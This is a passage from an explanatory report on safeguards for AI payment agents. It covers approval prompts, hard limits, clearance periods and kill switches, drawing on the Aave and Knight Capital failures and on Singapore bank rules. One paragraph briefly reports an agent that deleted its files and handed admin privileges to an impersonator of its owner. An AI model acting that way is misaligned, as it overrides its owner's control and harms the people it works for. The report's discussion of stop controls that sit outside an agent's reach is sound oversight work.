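The table suggests how a firm might combine the remedies.

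| Payment | What happens before the money leaves |
|---|---|
| A five-cent data purchase | Software checks the budget and the seller, with no prompt |
| A $50 transfer whose fee has risen from $4 to $31 | The agent waits for a lower fee, or the user retypes $31 to pay now |
| A $5,567 payment that now costs $5,581 | Software accepts it if it is within the owner's limit; otherwise the owner chooses between the providers |
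| A $5,000 invoice with new bank details | The bank checks the name, and the bookkeeper phones the supplier even if it matches |
| A first payment of $200,000 to a new supplier | The bank checks the name, two people approve the payee and a maximum total, and the agent waits overnight before getting a final quote |

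## What do two costly failures at Aave in March 2026 show?

Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, had two costly failures in March 2026. On March 10, an automated program changed a setting without anyone's approval, and borrowers lost money. On March 12, a person approved a disastrous trade that automated routing had found. Neither failure involved an agent built on a language model, but both are useful for judging approval checkpoints because the blockchain recorded every transaction and the companies involved published detailed accounts.

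### The $50 million swap

The user had deposited about $50.4 million of USDT, a dollar stablecoin, with Aave and wanted to exchange it for a deposit in AAVE, the service's own token. *How Three Infrastructure Failures Turned a $50M Collateral Swap into $36K* (Antoine, 2026) gives a market price of about $111 per AAVE. At that price, the deposit was worth about 454,000 AAVE, but the user received 327, worth about $36,000.

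Aave's website sent the order to CoW Swap, a trading service that uses solvers. Three of them offered quotes, according to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026). The best quotes would have returned AAVE worth $5 million to $6 million, already a loss of about 90%. But CoW Swap tests each quote before using it, and the test rejected any route that needed more than 12 million units of gas, a measure of the computation a transaction requires. CoW later described this limit as outdated code. The only quote that passed was for about 329 AAVE, and the order's minimum was based on it.

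CoW had good reason to test quotes. *CIP-72* (harisang, felixhenneke and hchone, 2025), a July 2025 proposal to CoW's token holders, reported that many solvers quoted optimistic prices and then didn't match them when filling orders. The $5 to 6 million may never have been available either. The best route would have failed even without CoW's ceiling, because it needed about 20 million units of gas, more than Ethereum allows in one transaction, according to Live Bitcoin News' *CoW Protocol Breaks Down $50M Aave v3 Trade Disaster* (2026).

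After the user signed, the solvers competed to fill the order. One of them, which CoW calls Solver E, won two auctions with a much better route but never submitted a transaction. It then stopped bidding, and a solver with a much worse route won by default. CoW's software could not detect that a winner kept failing to deliver.

The minimum that should have protected the user at this point was only about 325 AAVE, so even the worst route met it. If the minimum had been close to the market price, no solver could have met it, and the user would have kept the $50.4 million.

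### A $37 million order in a $73,000 pool

Ehsan1579 (2026), in *50 million USDT exchanged for 35,000 USD AAVE*, reconstructed the route from blockchain records:

1. The solver redeemed the user's deposit for 50,432,688 USDT.
2. It exchanged the USDT for 17,958 WETH in a large pool on Uniswap.
3. It exchanged the WETH for AAVE in a tiny pool on SushiSwap, another exchange.
4. It deposited the AAVE with Aave on the user's behalf.

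In the second step, the user paid about $2,808 per WETH when the market price was about $2,060, though Ehsan1579 calls the price paid normal. The WETH was therefore worth about $37 million, and the user had lost about $13 million before reaching the last pool.

That pool held 331.63 AAVE and 17.65 WETH, worth about $73,000 in total. The pool formula from the first section gives

331.63 × 17,958/(17.65 + 17,958) ≈ 331.3 AAVE

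which matches the recorded result. About half the pool's value was in AAVE, so no order of any size could have obtained more than roughly $36,500 from it. The first $1 million of WETH would have bought about 320 AAVE. The other $36 million bought about 11 more.

In the same block, a trading bot sold AAVE into the pool and took out nearly all the WETH. Ehsan1579 found that the user's trade was the first in the block to touch the pool, which contradicts some reports that this was a sandwich attack. The bot profited from the terrible price but didn't cause it. CoW suspects that the order, though sent privately, leaked before it went through, which may have helped the bot. The user would have lost about the same amount without the bot, according to *Price Impact Kills* (2026), an article on Rekt, a site that covers cryptocurrency losses.

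### Why a slippage limit couldn't help

On the day of the swap, Kulechov (2026), Aave's founder, wrote that the website had warned the user about "extraordinary slippage". But slippage was small. Grabina (2026), an Aave engineer, explained that the order had a slippage tolerance of 1.21% and that the real problem was the quote. Working back from the minimum the user signed gives a quote of 328.93 AAVE:

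328.93 × (1 − 0.0121) = 324.95 AAVE

The user received 327.24 AAVE, 0.5% less than the quote and 0.7% more than the minimum. Judged by slippage alone, the trade went well. Even a slippage tolerance of zero would have raised the minimum only to about 329 AAVE, which the pool's output was enough to cover.

Grabina says the quote was less than 140 AAVE, but CoW's figure of 329 fits the signed minimum better. Either quote would have meant a loss of more than 99.9%.

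Checking the order against a reference price would have exposed the problem. If the order had required at least 95% of the market value, the minimum would have been about 432,000 AAVE instead of 325. That rule would also have correctly rejected the quotes worth $5 million to $6 million. The user was trying to buy about 3% of all AAVE in one order, which no exchange could have filled at a reasonable price. Buying smaller amounts over days or weeks would have given other traders time to refill the pools.

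According to Ehsan1579, CoW's code accepted a quote as reasonable if its gas cost was positive and it returned more than zero. A later check compared the order with the quote, but nothing compared the quote with the market, so an absurd quote could pass every check if the order was consistent with it.

### Aave and CoW explain the loss differently

In its post-mortem, Aave blamed the loss mainly on sending a large trade through a market with too little liquidity, according to yyctrader's *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss*. CoW, in its own post-mortem, put more weight on its own faults: the gas ceiling, the solver that didn't deliver and the suspected leak.

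The figures support Aave's explanation for most of the loss. Even at the best quotes, the user would have lost around $45 million, so CoW's gas ceiling and Solver E's failures explain at most $5 to 6 million, or about a ninth of the total. But a lack of liquidity doesn't explain why the website let the user place the order.

An earlier version of the website might not have allowed the trade. Marc Zeller, who founded a group that worked on Aave's governance, said that it had a hard limit of about 30%. Aave Labs, the company that runs the website, replaced the swap software in December 2025, and the new version had no such limit. Zeller wasn't a neutral witness, because he was in a dispute with Aave Labs and had just announced his group's departure. But other software did have a hard limit. According to Rekt, the founder of DefiLlama posted a screenshot of its free trading tool refusing the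 same trade.

An upgrade can remove a limit without anyone intending it. A firm that relies on limits to control an agent should therefore retest them whenever the software changes, for example by trying a payment that ought to fail.

### The box the user ticked

The website displayed "High price impact (99.9%)" and made the user tick a box to accept a possible 100% loss. Aave's records show that the user did this on a phone. The approval checkpoint worked as designed but didn't prevent the loss.

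This fits the evidence that people often approve prompts without reading them properly, but nobody knows why this user ticked the box. The user had not contacted Aave or CoW by the time of the post-mortems. Antoine mentions an unproven theory that the loss was a deliberate way to move money, in which case a better prompt would have made no difference.

If it was a mistake, the wording may have contributed. "Price impact" is a technical term, and 99.9% is less concrete than a sum of money. CoW acknowledged that people can click through such a warning without grasping what it means in dollars, especially on a phone, according to Live Bitcoin News. A clearer prompt might have read:

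> **You would lose about $50.4 million.**
>
> You pay $50,432,688 and receive AAVE worth about $36,000.

Ticking the box to accept the risk did little to protect the user, but after the trade it gave the companies a reason to treat the loss as the user's own. Kulechov stressed that the trade could not have gone ahead unless the user accepted the risk. Aave offered to return only its fees, which it first estimated at $600,000 and later revised to $110,368. CoW also offered to refund its fees.

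### Aave Shield

Aave responded with Aave Shield, which blocks any swap with a price impact above 25% unless the user turns the protection off in the settings. It would have stopped the March 12 trade, even at the better quotes.

A 25% limit on price impact still allows large losses. In a simple pool, the price impact reaches 25% when the order is a third as large as the pool's holding of the asset being sold. If the pool holds $1,000,000 on each side, a $333,000 order would lose about $83,000 and still be allowed. A $50.4 million order with a 24% price impact would lose $12.1 million. A second limit, set in dollars, would catch these cases.

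CoW argues that blocking trades takes away choices people may need. If a stablecoin is collapsing, someone might reasonably sell at a 40% loss to avoid losing everything. Shield still allows such a sale but makes it harder to do by accident. As with other limits, an AI agent shouldn't be able to change Shield's setting itself. CoW and Aave have also discussed compulsory cooling-off periods for very large orders.

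### The price error on March 10

The earlier failure involved loans. Aave lets people borrow against cryptocurrency they deposit as collateral. If the collateral's recorded value falls too low compared with the debt, anyone can repay some of the debt and take collateral worth slightly more in return, which is called liquidation. Borrowers can therefore lose their collateral because of an error in the recorded price, even if the market hasn't moved.

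The collateral in this case was wstETH, a token that represents ether on which the holder earns rewards. Its value rises slowly against stETH, a related token. An attacker who could inflate this exchange rate could borrow money against collateral that wasn't really worth enough, so Aave limits how fast the recorded rate can rise:

cap = stored rate + permitted growth per second × seconds since the stored date

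If the actual rate is above the cap, Aave uses the cap instead. This works only if the stored rate is the rate from the stored date.

Chaos Labs, a risk management firm, ran an automated program, called a risk agent, that updated these settings. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains what went wrong. The program calculated that the stored rate should be 1.2282, the actual rate seven days earlier. The old stored rate was 1.1572, and a safety rule allowed it to rise by no more than 3% every three days. The program therefore stored the highest rate it could:

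1.1572 × 1.03 = 1.1919

But no such rule applied to the date. The program set it to seven days earlier, as planned. Seven days of permitted growth brought the cap to about 1.1939, while the actual rate was about 1.2285. Aave used the lower figure, so it undervalued wstETH by about 2.85%.

At the permitted growth rate, the program needed to pair a stored rate of 1.1919 with a date about four months in the past, not seven days. It could instead have left the old settings in place until someone worked out how to update them safely.

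### Two minutes of liquidations

A fall of 2.85% was enough to trigger liquidations because some people had borrowed almost as much as Aave allowed. According to LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), an early report by another firm that monitors Aave's risks, there were 47 liquidations across 34 accounts in about two minutes.

LlamaRisk estimated that the borrowers lost $1.03 million. About $761,000 of this came from the low price of the collateral, and $267,000 came from the bonuses that liquidators receive. Chaos Labs estimated the loss at about 499 ETH, worth almost the same amount. The widely reported figure of $26 million is the size of the liquidations, in which liquidators repaid about $26.6 million of debt and took about $27.6 million of collateral.

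### The checks that missed it

Aave's token holders had authorised the risk agent about two hours earlier, and this was its first update. Other software applied the update one block later without human review, according to Rekt's *Aave*.

Chaos Labs had automatic checks. It said in a follow-up that it simulated and tested updates before sending them, and had safely made thousands of earlier changes to Aave's settings. But its tests didn't cover a stored rate that was more than a year out of date. The actual rate normally rises by less than 0.1% a week, so an up-to-date setting would never have come near the 3% limit, whereas this one needed to rise by 6.1%.

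LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), a reply to Chaos Labs, argues that a simulation could easily have caught the mistake by checking whether the new cap, 1.1939, was below the current rate of 1.2285.

Rekt cites a report that a similar mismatch had occurred about a month earlier, when the risk agent wasn't yet connected to Aave and couldn't cause harm. If so, the fault had already appeared in testing, but nobody acted on it.

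LlamaRisk spotted the liquidations within minutes of their start and alerted the other firms. LTV Protocol, an outside project, posted about the wrong price before the official explanation appeared. But the liquidations were over in two minutes. Chaos Labs confirmed that it had paused its updates 87 minutes after the error, and the correct price returned after 4 hours and 8 minutes. Monitoring helped people find and fix the fault, but not in time to protect these borrowers from liquidation.

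### Refunds and proposed safeguards

The borrowers had approved nothing, and Chaos Labs promised to reimburse them fully. The next day, TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) proposed refunds of 512.19 ETH, or about $1.06 million. About 155 ETH had already been recovered, which left 357.56 ETH for Aave's treasury to pay. According to Rekt, one delegate supported the refunds but wanted the firm responsible to repay the treasury, arguing that firms would otherwise have little financial reason to prevent such mistakes.

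Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for the update and planned several changes. Its program would check that a new cap left some room for growth above the current rate, and would choose a date that matched the stored rate. If the 3% rule meant an update would take too many steps, people would intervene.

The firm was wary of another suggestion, to pause liquidations automatically whenever the cap pushed a price down unusually far. The cap sometimes has to be below the market rate to block a manipulated price. This is a fair objection to a rule that applies all the time, but less so to a check on new settings, because software can tell whether the cap suddenly fell below the market after someone changed a setting or stayed put while the market jumped.

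LlamaRisk asked for the power to co-sign changes and for an independent review before any new risk agent goes live. The review would examine what would happen if the agent made the most extreme change its limits allowed. LlamaRisk would gain influence from these proposals and is partly funded by Aave's token holders, but the question is worth asking about any financial agent.

Aave Labs has since launched Aave Checkpoint, which simulates governance proposals and has AI agents analyse them before they take effect, according to ChainCatcher's *Aave Labs launches AI-driven governance security system Aave Checkpoint*. A system like this could examine a proposal to authorise a risk agent, but it might not examine the updates the agent makes afterwards, such as the one that caused the damage on March 10.

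### What would have stopped each failure?

The table shows how four safeguards might have worked in each case.

| Safeguard | March 12 swap | March 10 price error |
|---|---|---|
| Approval checkpoint | There was one, and the user approved the trade | There was none for the update. A reviewer could have stopped it, but only if they understood its effect |
| Change view | It would have needed to compare the quote with the market price, since there were no earlier approved terms | It could have shown that the recorded price of wstETH would fall from about $2,535 to $2,463 |
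| Hard limit | A limit based on a reference price would have blocked the trade | A rule against new settings that lower the current price would have blocked the update |
| Delay | The user might have reconsidered or asked someone for advice | It would have given people time to run a simulation, but without a check the same error would only have happened later |

A hard limit is the most reliable safeguard in both cases because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem, but it has to limit the outcome that matters. The swap had a strict limit on slippage but not on how much the user would lose. The price update had a strict limit on the stored rate but not on the price Aave would record.

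The 3% rule even contributed to the error because it changed one of two linked settings but not the other. When a limit prevents an agent from doing what it intended, the agent should usually stop instead of doing as much as the limit allows. For example, an agent that has to pay a €5,000 invoice but can spend only €3,000 shouldn't send the supplier €3,000.

An approval checkpoint on March 10 could easily have failed too. The update lowered the cap even though it raised the stored rate from 1.1572 to 1.1919, because the new date removed more than a year of permitted growth. A reviewer who saw only the two rates might have assumed that the cap would rise. The approval prompt would have needed to show the effect on the price, and ideally how many accounts would be liquidated.

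Aave could avoid a prompt for every routine update by requiring approval only for a new agent's first few updates and for any update that hits a limit. The March 10 update met both conditions.

Another day's delay would have done little harm on March 10, because the stored rate had already been out of date for more than a year. How much a delay would have hurt the user making the swap depends on why they wanted AAVE that day, which nobody has explained. But a delay wouldn't have improved the quote, so the user would also have needed to get a new one or cancel the order.

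## How can a person pause or stop an agent that is already spending?

Chaos Labs paused its program 87 minutes after the price error of March 10, but the liquidations had taken only two minutes. A person can also stop a payment agent too late, because by the time they notice a problem, the agent may have sent orders that will go through even if it is stopped.

### Four levels of stopping

A user can hold new transactions, cancel pending ones, revoke the agent's credentials (the keys, tokens or card numbers it pays with) or freeze the whole account.

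| Level | Who can trigger it | How fast it acts | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold new transactions | The user, the wallet provider or a monitoring program | At once, if the wallet checks every order | Orders the agent has already sent |
| Cancel pending transactions | The user or provider, through whoever holds the order | Almost at once on many exchanges; a bank may take hours or refuse | Anything already executed |
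| Revoke credentials | The account owner or the firm that issued them | At once if someone checks each payment online; otherwise when the credential expires | Orders already accepted, and payments made with other credentials |
| Freeze the account | The owner, the bank and sometimes the police | Usually within minutes | Money that has already left |

A freeze is the least selective of the four, since it also blocks the owner's bill payments. Someone other than the owner may impose it. In September 2026, for example, Singapore's parliament passed a law that lets police ask banks to restrict the accounts of suspected scam mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money, according to AsiaOne's *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities* (2026).

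The right level depends on what has gone wrong. A hold in the agent's app is enough if the agent keeps choosing overpriced hotels, but it won't stop someone who has stolen the agent's key, because they can spend without the app.

The order of the steps can also matter, because an owner who starts by destroying the agent's only key may lose the chance to cancel a pending transaction. On many blockchains, nobody can withdraw a pending transaction, but the sender can often replace it by submitting another signed with the same key, with the same sequence number and a higher fee.

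How quickly a person can revoke an agent's token depends on how the recipient checks it. If the recipient can check the token without contacting anyone, revoking it is extremely hard or even impossible, according to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026). An online check solves this but slows down every transaction. The other option is a token that expires after about five minutes unless the agent renews it. A faulty agent that paid $100 every ten seconds could still spend $3,000 in that time, so short-lived tokens work best with a spending limit.

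Agents can also pass their authority to other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system in which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. Revoking credentials this way is easiest if one firm runs all the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that controls are no longer in a firm's hands when its agents deal with agents run by others. If a firm's AI travel agent has passed a task to another company's booking agent, the firm may have to ask that company to stop it.

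### Why the control has to be outside the agent

Like a spending limit, a stop control is unreliable if it depends on the agent obeying it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends stop controls that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. For payments, this means putting the control in the wallet, bank or exchange, where it can reject an order whatever the agent does.

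Closing an agent's app or cancelling its task doesn't guarantee that it will stop spending. MCP and A2A are two widely used protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that cancellation in these protocols is a request and doesn't prove that the work has stopped. A message may already be in another firm's queue, or a timer may be about to start a payment.

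Zhu and Wang tested whether stopping an agent also stops actions it has already scheduled. The actions still went through in two runs where only the task was cancelled, and in one where the agent's authority was withdrawn in a central record. They failed when the service that would carry them out also checked for the withdrawal. The tests were small and didn't involve real payment firms, but they support putting the final check in the service that sends the money.

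Some agents stop too readily. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. A stop control should therefore verify who is using it. A mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart, so a firm could let any of several employees pause an agent but allow only the owner to restart it.

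### Payments already on their way

*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel business whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment. No reply arrives, so the business pauses the agent. The payment may still be in a queue, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. If someone restarts the agent and it retries the payment, the business could pay $400.

The business needs to check separately whether any more money can leave and which payments have already gone through. If the hotel payment has gone through, no more money can leave, but the accounts will be wrong until someone finds out about the payment. Until then, the business can set aside $200 to cover it.

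Nandi and colleagues propose a payment service that sits between the agent and the payment provider and follows three rules:

1. It records each payment before giving it permission to proceed.
2. When someone stops the agent, it accepts no new payments, so the list of records is complete.
3. It closes the books only when every payment on the list has either gone through or permanently failed.

A timeout doesn't count as a failure under the third rule, and neither does a request to cancel.

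The researchers used a proof checker to prove that these rules work if their assumptions hold. They also tested the service with scripted agents and a simulated provider. When one script sent 20 requests for eight payments, the service attempted only eight charges. In 40 cases, it never charged twice or closed the books too early.

The service can stop only the payments that go through it. If an employee has a second set of credentials for the same account, a payment made with them could bypass the service and would not appear in its records. Before relying on a stop control, a firm should therefore list every key, card and direct debit that can take money from the account.

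### A transfer stopped halfway

A pause can interrupt a payment when only some of its steps are complete. Suppose the Chicago firm's agent is paying the supplier in Lyon with a euro stablecoin. It spends $5,560 on tokens and moves them to a second blockchain, where a payout firm can exchange them for euros in a bank account. After fees, 5,015 tokens arrive. The payout firm would keep 15 and send the supplier €5,000, but the owner pauses the agent before this last step.

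The owner can finish the payment, reverse it or hold the tokens. Suppose that moving the tokens back costs $10 and the owner can sell them for $1.09 each. Reversing now would return

5,015 × $1.09 − $10 = $5,456

which is $104 less than the owner spent. The table shows the cost of each choice if the euro's price in dollars stays the same, falls by 2% or rises by 2% by tomorrow.

| Choice | Euro unchanged | Euro falls 2% | Euro rises 2% |
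|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | $5,560 | $5,560 | $5,560 |
| Hold, then finish tomorrow | $5,560 | $5,560 | $5,560 |
| Reverse now and never pay | $104 | $104 | $104 |
| Hold, then reverse tomorrow and never pay | $104 | $213 | A gain of $6 |
| Reverse now, then pay tomorrow after all | $5,664 | $5,552 | $5,775 |

Holding the payment costs little here if the owner still intends to pay, because both the debt and the tokens are in euros. The main risks are a late payment and a fall in the token's value. If the token fell to €0.97, the supplier would receive about €150 less than it is owed.

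The potential loss from a pause depends heavily on which intermediate asset the agent is holding. If the agent had stopped while holding a dollar stablecoin, a 2% rise in the euro would add about $111 to the cost of the invoice. If it had stopped while holding $5,560 in ether, a 5% fall in ether's price would cost $278. An agent that may have to pause should avoid routes that pass through a volatile asset, or at least get the payout quote before it converts anything.

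The best choice also depends on why the owner paused. If the fees were higher than expected, most of that money is already gone, and reversing would cost more than finishing. If the supplier's bank details look suspicious, the owner should hold the tokens until someone has phoned the supplier. If the agent itself may be compromised, the owner should move the tokens to an account it can't use, and have a person complete the payment. This requires a recovery key on both blockchains.

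Sometimes none of the three options is available while the tokens are moving between the two blockchains, because there is nothing to cancel or sell until they arrive. The pause screen should show where the money is and which options are available, since "Paused" alone could suggest that the money is still in the owner's account.

When the owner resumes the payment, the agent should recheck the balance, the quote and the supplier's details. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends pairing stop controls with safe ways to restart, in case the interruption was unnecessary.

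### When nobody answers

The safe default for a purchase is not to buy. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, requires the agent to request a review if an action breaks the user's rules. If the request expires, which happens after 30 minutes by default, the action doesn't go ahead. The user may miss a good price but keeps the money. For something with a deadline, such as an invoice, the agent can also contact a second person before the deadline.

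When an investment is losing money, waiting can be the most expensive choice. Suppose a trader has borrowed $7,000 against ether now worth $9,000. The lender can liquidate the ether if the debt exceeds 80% of the ether's value, which happens when that value falls below $8,750. The agent asks whether to repay part of the loan, but the trader is asleep. If the ether falls another 3%, to $8,730, the lender can begin liquidating it.

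The trader could instead have agreed in advance to let the agent repay up to $1,500 from a reserve if nobody answered within ten minutes. Repaying the full amount would reduce the debt to $5,500, and the ether's value could then fall another 24%, to $6,875, before liquidation.

This default is fairly safe because the agent can only reduce the risk, by a fixed amount and with money set aside for the purpose. It can't borrow more or open a new position. Selling everything would be a riskier default, since the price might recover an hour later. Before doing either, the agent should check the price against a second source.

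A kill switch that cancels every pending order would also cancel those that protect a trader from losses, such as an order to sell if the price falls below a certain level. A trading agent therefore needs at least two kinds of stop. One blocks new positions but keeps protective orders, and the other also closes existing positions, which may mean selling at a poor price.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

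Financial firms already know that stopping a system too slowly can be expensive. On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, describes what happened.

Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the last one. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders happened to activate it. The old code no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. From 212 customer orders, it made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 per second.

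Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the damage:

- Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, the first about an hour and a half ahead. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but the monitoring tool didn't display the limits and couldn't block orders.
- The account where the unwanted trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop trading.
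- While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that worked. This activated the old code on those servers too.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock by mistake and had mistakenly sold another $3.15 billion. If these positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Nobody can press a button that fast, so only an automatic limit could have kept the loss small.

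A person could still have saved millions of dollars by stopping the system, since each minute cost about $10 million on average. But Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. The SEC concluded that the engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. For a payment agent, the equivalent rule would be to stop it before investigating.

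After Knight stopped the orders, it still owned billions of dollars of unwanted stock, just as the Chicago owner would still hold the stablecoins after pausing the transfer.

### What trading rules require

Knight had broken the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. These brokers must have controls designed to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

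Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires an investment firm that uses algorithmic trading to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order.

That second requirement would be useful for payment agents too. If three agents share one account and one key, the owner may have to stop all three to stop the one at fault. With separate keys or card numbers, the owner can cancel one agent's orders and leave the others running.

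Article 12 covers only unexecuted orders, so it doesn't require a firm to reverse trades or close positions. Neither rule applies to an agent that shops for someone or to a person who runs a trading agent from their own cryptocurrency wallet.

### The EU AI Act's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers more than trading, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must then be able to "come to a halt in a safe state".

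The Act doesn't define a safe state for a half-finished payment. It is also unlikely to cover most payment agents. The financial uses on its high-risk list are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, and an agent that only pays its owner's bills does neither.

These duties aren't in force yet, even for high-risk systems. A postponement in July 2026 moved their start to December 2, 2027 for the uses on the list, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

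### The kill switch at Singapore's banks

Singapore's banks already give customers an emergency kill switch. In December 2021 and January 2022, about 790 customers of the bank OCBC lost a total of S$13.7 million to phishing attacks. The Monetary Authority of Singapore and Association of Banks in Singapore (2022) then announced that banks would have to offer the switch by the end of October 2022. Customers can typically use it through an app or by phone.

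Bank kill switches don't all stop the same payments. The Star's *What does a bank's 'kill switch' kill?* (2024) reports that a customer asked the bank POSB to freeze his cards and savings, but a hacker still took S$3,000 by topping up the customer's Wise e-wallet from his POSB account. The top-ups used Giro, which POSB's switch didn't block. Giro is a direct debit system in which the customer authorises the link once and doesn't have to approve later payments.

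At the time, the switches at OCBC, Citibank and HSBC blocked Giro, while those at five other banks, including POSB and its parent DBS, did not. DBS said it wanted to avoid disrupting salaries and regular bills, though customers could ask it to block Giro as well. *Kill Switch*, on the government's anti-scam site ScamShield, says the switch disables Giro transfers and other recurring payments, without distinguishing between banks. DBS's *Safety Switch*, however, says existing Giro arrangements continue by default.

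An agent could still be able to spend after a user freezes their bank account. If the user has linked the agent's wallet to the account by direct debit, the freeze may leave that link active. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects banks to tell customers which transactions will continue and let them disable those too. A payment agent's stop screen could do the same.

A broad freeze disrupts more than the agent's spending. HSBC's switch also stops salary payments and loan repayments, and the customer has to visit a branch to unblock the account. According to POSB's *Safety Switch*, the bank permanently closes any card the customer has added to a digital wallet such as Apple Pay. Someone who only suspects that an agent is misbehaving may hesitate to use such a switch. A switch that cuts off only the agent would be easier to use early.

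Neither MAS nor the banks appear to have published how many people have used the switch or how much money it has saved. The nearest figure is for Money Lock, which lets customers set aside savings that nobody can transfer digitally. About 38,000 account holders had locked away S$3.2 billion within roughly two months of its launch in November 2023, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore’s ‘Money Lock’ Safeguards S$3.2 Billion Across 38,000 Bank Accounts* (2024). The average was about S$84,000 each. These figures show that some people will protect their savings in advance, but not whether they would use a switch in time.

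Many scam victims wouldn't think to use a switch to stop payments. In 79% of scam cases in the first half of 2025, the victims made or authorised the transfers, according to Gan (2026) in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework*. Gan, who chairs MAS, adds that banks try to recall stolen money but may fail because scammers move it quickly through many accounts.

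### Controls in current agent products

On Base, a user can revoke a spend permission, and the contract will then block further withdrawals. But the revocation is a blockchain transaction, so a withdrawal processed before it will still go through. Revoking also doesn't return money the app has already taken.

Each approval in Stripe's Link covers only one purchase, so a customer has less to revoke. But disconnecting the agent doesn't necessarily cancel a purchase they have already approved, so a customer who later changes their mind may have to ask the merchant to cancel it.

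Signed mandates expire automatically, which helps if nobody notices a problem. But some can last for weeks, so the user needs a way to revoke them, and whoever accepts the payment needs to check that the mandate is still valid.

Other controls act on the computer that runs the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes OpenShell, NVIDIA software that runs agents in an isolated environment. Restarting the environment creates new credentials and invalidates the old ones. NVIDIA says that Sentry, a hardware design, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted area. Neither would recall a transfer that a bank had already accepted.

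### Clearance periods

A clearance period is a compulsory wait between an agent's order and its execution, so that a revocation can take effect first. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes one for blockchain transactions, measured in blocks, or batches of transactions. In the paper's example, an agent submits a $50,000 trade that can't go through for 64 blocks. The agent's owner becomes suspicious and revokes its authority five blocks later. The network needs about 20 blocks to make the revocation final, so it takes effect at block 25. When the trade comes up at block 64, the contract checks the agent's authority again and rejects the trade.

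If Alice had waited until block 50, the revocation would have become final at about block 70, and the trade could have gone through. So she has about 44 blocks to act. That is almost nine minutes on a network with 12-second blocks, but only 88 seconds with two-second blocks. A monitoring program could react in 88 seconds, but Alice would probably need to be watching.

Singapore's banks use a much longer period for people. If transfers rapidly drain more than half of an account with at least S$50,000, the bank must block further transfers or hold them for at least 24 hours. NTU (2025) quotes a member of DBS's anti-scam team as saying that "quite a number of customers" cancel the transfers themselves in that time, including some who had argued with the bank, but it doesn't give a figure.

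The delay also affects genuine payments, and customers have complained. One suggested exempting transfers to people's own accounts at other banks. Ong-Ang and Chew (2025), in *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response*, replied that scammers sometimes move money through a victim's own accounts first, and that a bank can't confirm who owns an account elsewhere. Recurring Giro payments and bills from recognised organisations are exempt.

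If the customer does nothing, the bank releases a held transfer after 24 hours, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025). This is the opposite of AESP's default. Releasing the transfer makes some sense if the customer made it personally, since they have already decided once. But if an agent started it, the customer may not know about it, so their silence is much weaker evidence that they agree. A bank that can identify transfers started by agents should cancel a large one unless the customer confirms it.

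*RAILS* (2026), which proposes a clearing step for purchases by agents, gives the example of an agent that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong week. The authorisation is valid and the airline is honest, so neither a fraud check nor a revocation check would find anything wrong. A clearance period would help only if, before it ended, someone compared the flight dates with the traveller's plans.
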